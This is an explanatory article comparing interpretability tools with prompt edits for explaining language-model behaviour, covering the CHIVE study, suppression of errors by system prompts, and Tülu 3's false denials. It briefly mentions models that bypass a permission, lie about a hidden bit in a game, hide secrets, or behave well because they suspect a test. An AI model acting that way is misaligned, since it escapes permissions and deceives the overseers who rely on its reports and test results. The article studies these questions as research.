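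The tool outputs usually described the behaviour and the feature that the edit would change, but both were normally visible in the transcript already. The agent needed the causal link between them, which the autoencoder's descriptions included for only three of the 479 true claims that the team checked.

One likely reason is that an edit's effect is a difference between two runs, while the tools read activations from only one. As with a circuit found under one prefix, an accurate description of that run does not necessarily show what the model would do under a different prefix. The transcript also comes from a single run, but the agent can combine it with general knowledge of how language models respond to prompts.

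### How far the result reaches

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret or an unusual habit. In those tests, an investigator can search the activations for concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. But the cause in CHIVE's cases is part of the prompt, where anyone reading the transcript can find it.

The tools had read-only access to the model. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence about circuits found by intervention. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. The best achievable score is unknown because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

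Some researchers value these tools more for suggesting explanations than for testing them. The team examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause. When the team described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, the models named the same cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a careful reader could have come up with the same explanations without the tool.

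In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues discuss what this means for Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A system card might state that a model viewed bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permission had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a claim about how it would behave in a different situation. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive at most, and separating what the tools add from what the transcript already shows.

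The edits can also serve as training data. Two Qwen models trained on them became much better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. But in a separate test, a different model trained on the same examples predicted equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the models were using special access to their own internal states. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) applies the same method to Qwen3.6-27B.

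### Behaviour that a system prompt suppresses

Some odd behaviour is common only when the prefix is missing. When asked "Is 5+8=13?" with no system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The wording also mattered, in ways that are hard to explain. The model never objected to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" but always objected to "Is this true: 2+5=7?"

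Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found many such failures with an automated search. They then repeated the search with the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Failures still occurred, but they were much less frequent and harder to reproduce. Because this was a new search, the queries may have differed as well as the prefix.

There are at least two possible explanations. The published prompts describe in detail how Claude should behave, so their instructions may counteract the failures directly. Alternatively, any extra text may help by making the prompt less like the short training examples from which the model learned the habit.

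An experiment on Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, supports the second explanation. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples reject false claims about inventors, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues placed various examples before these questions without changing the questions. Every kind of example reduced the false denials, even correct rejections of false claims, the kind that had caused the false denials in training. Giving Claude an unrelated system prompt of the same length would show whether the second explanation also accounts for Claude's improvement.

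If researchers find a circuit for the "5+8=13" error using questions without a system prompt, the circuit might describe something that rarely happens in a product with a long system prompt. Researchers who want to explain a deployed model's behaviour should first check that it still occurs with the model's usual system prompt.

### What prompt edits and internal analysis can each show

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompt experiments are a form of behavioural science and a necessary complement to mechanistic interpretability. They say prompting has revealed abilities that nobody knew to look for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected.

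The main strength of a prompt edit is that it measures the full effect of a change on behaviour, including effects on where heads attend, which a frozen attribution graph leaves out. Prompt edits also work on models whose weights are not public. CHIVE's results suggest that, for simple behaviour with a cause in the prompt, running an edit is more reliable than reading activations.

Editing a prompt does not show how the model produced its answer. GPT-2 small can name the right person whichever order the names appear in, while sending different signals to the same attention head, and its answers alone would not reveal this. Edits can also miss a cause. If either of two lines in a system prompt is enough to produce a behaviour, deleting only one leaves the behaviour in place. For some questions, there may be no clean edit. To find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test,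 a researcher would have to make the situation look real without changing anything else that matters.

Internal analysis can detect information that the answer conceals, such as the true bit in Jayabahu's game when the model lies about it. Researchers still have to intervene to show that the model uses this information.

The two approaches work well together because an edit can identify the line that matters, and patching activations between the original and edited runs can then show which components carry its effect. Gao and Gao did this with prompts that differed in a single span. CHIVE has produced thousands of prompt pairs that researchers could use in the same way, although they would first need to adjust many of them so that the tokens line up.
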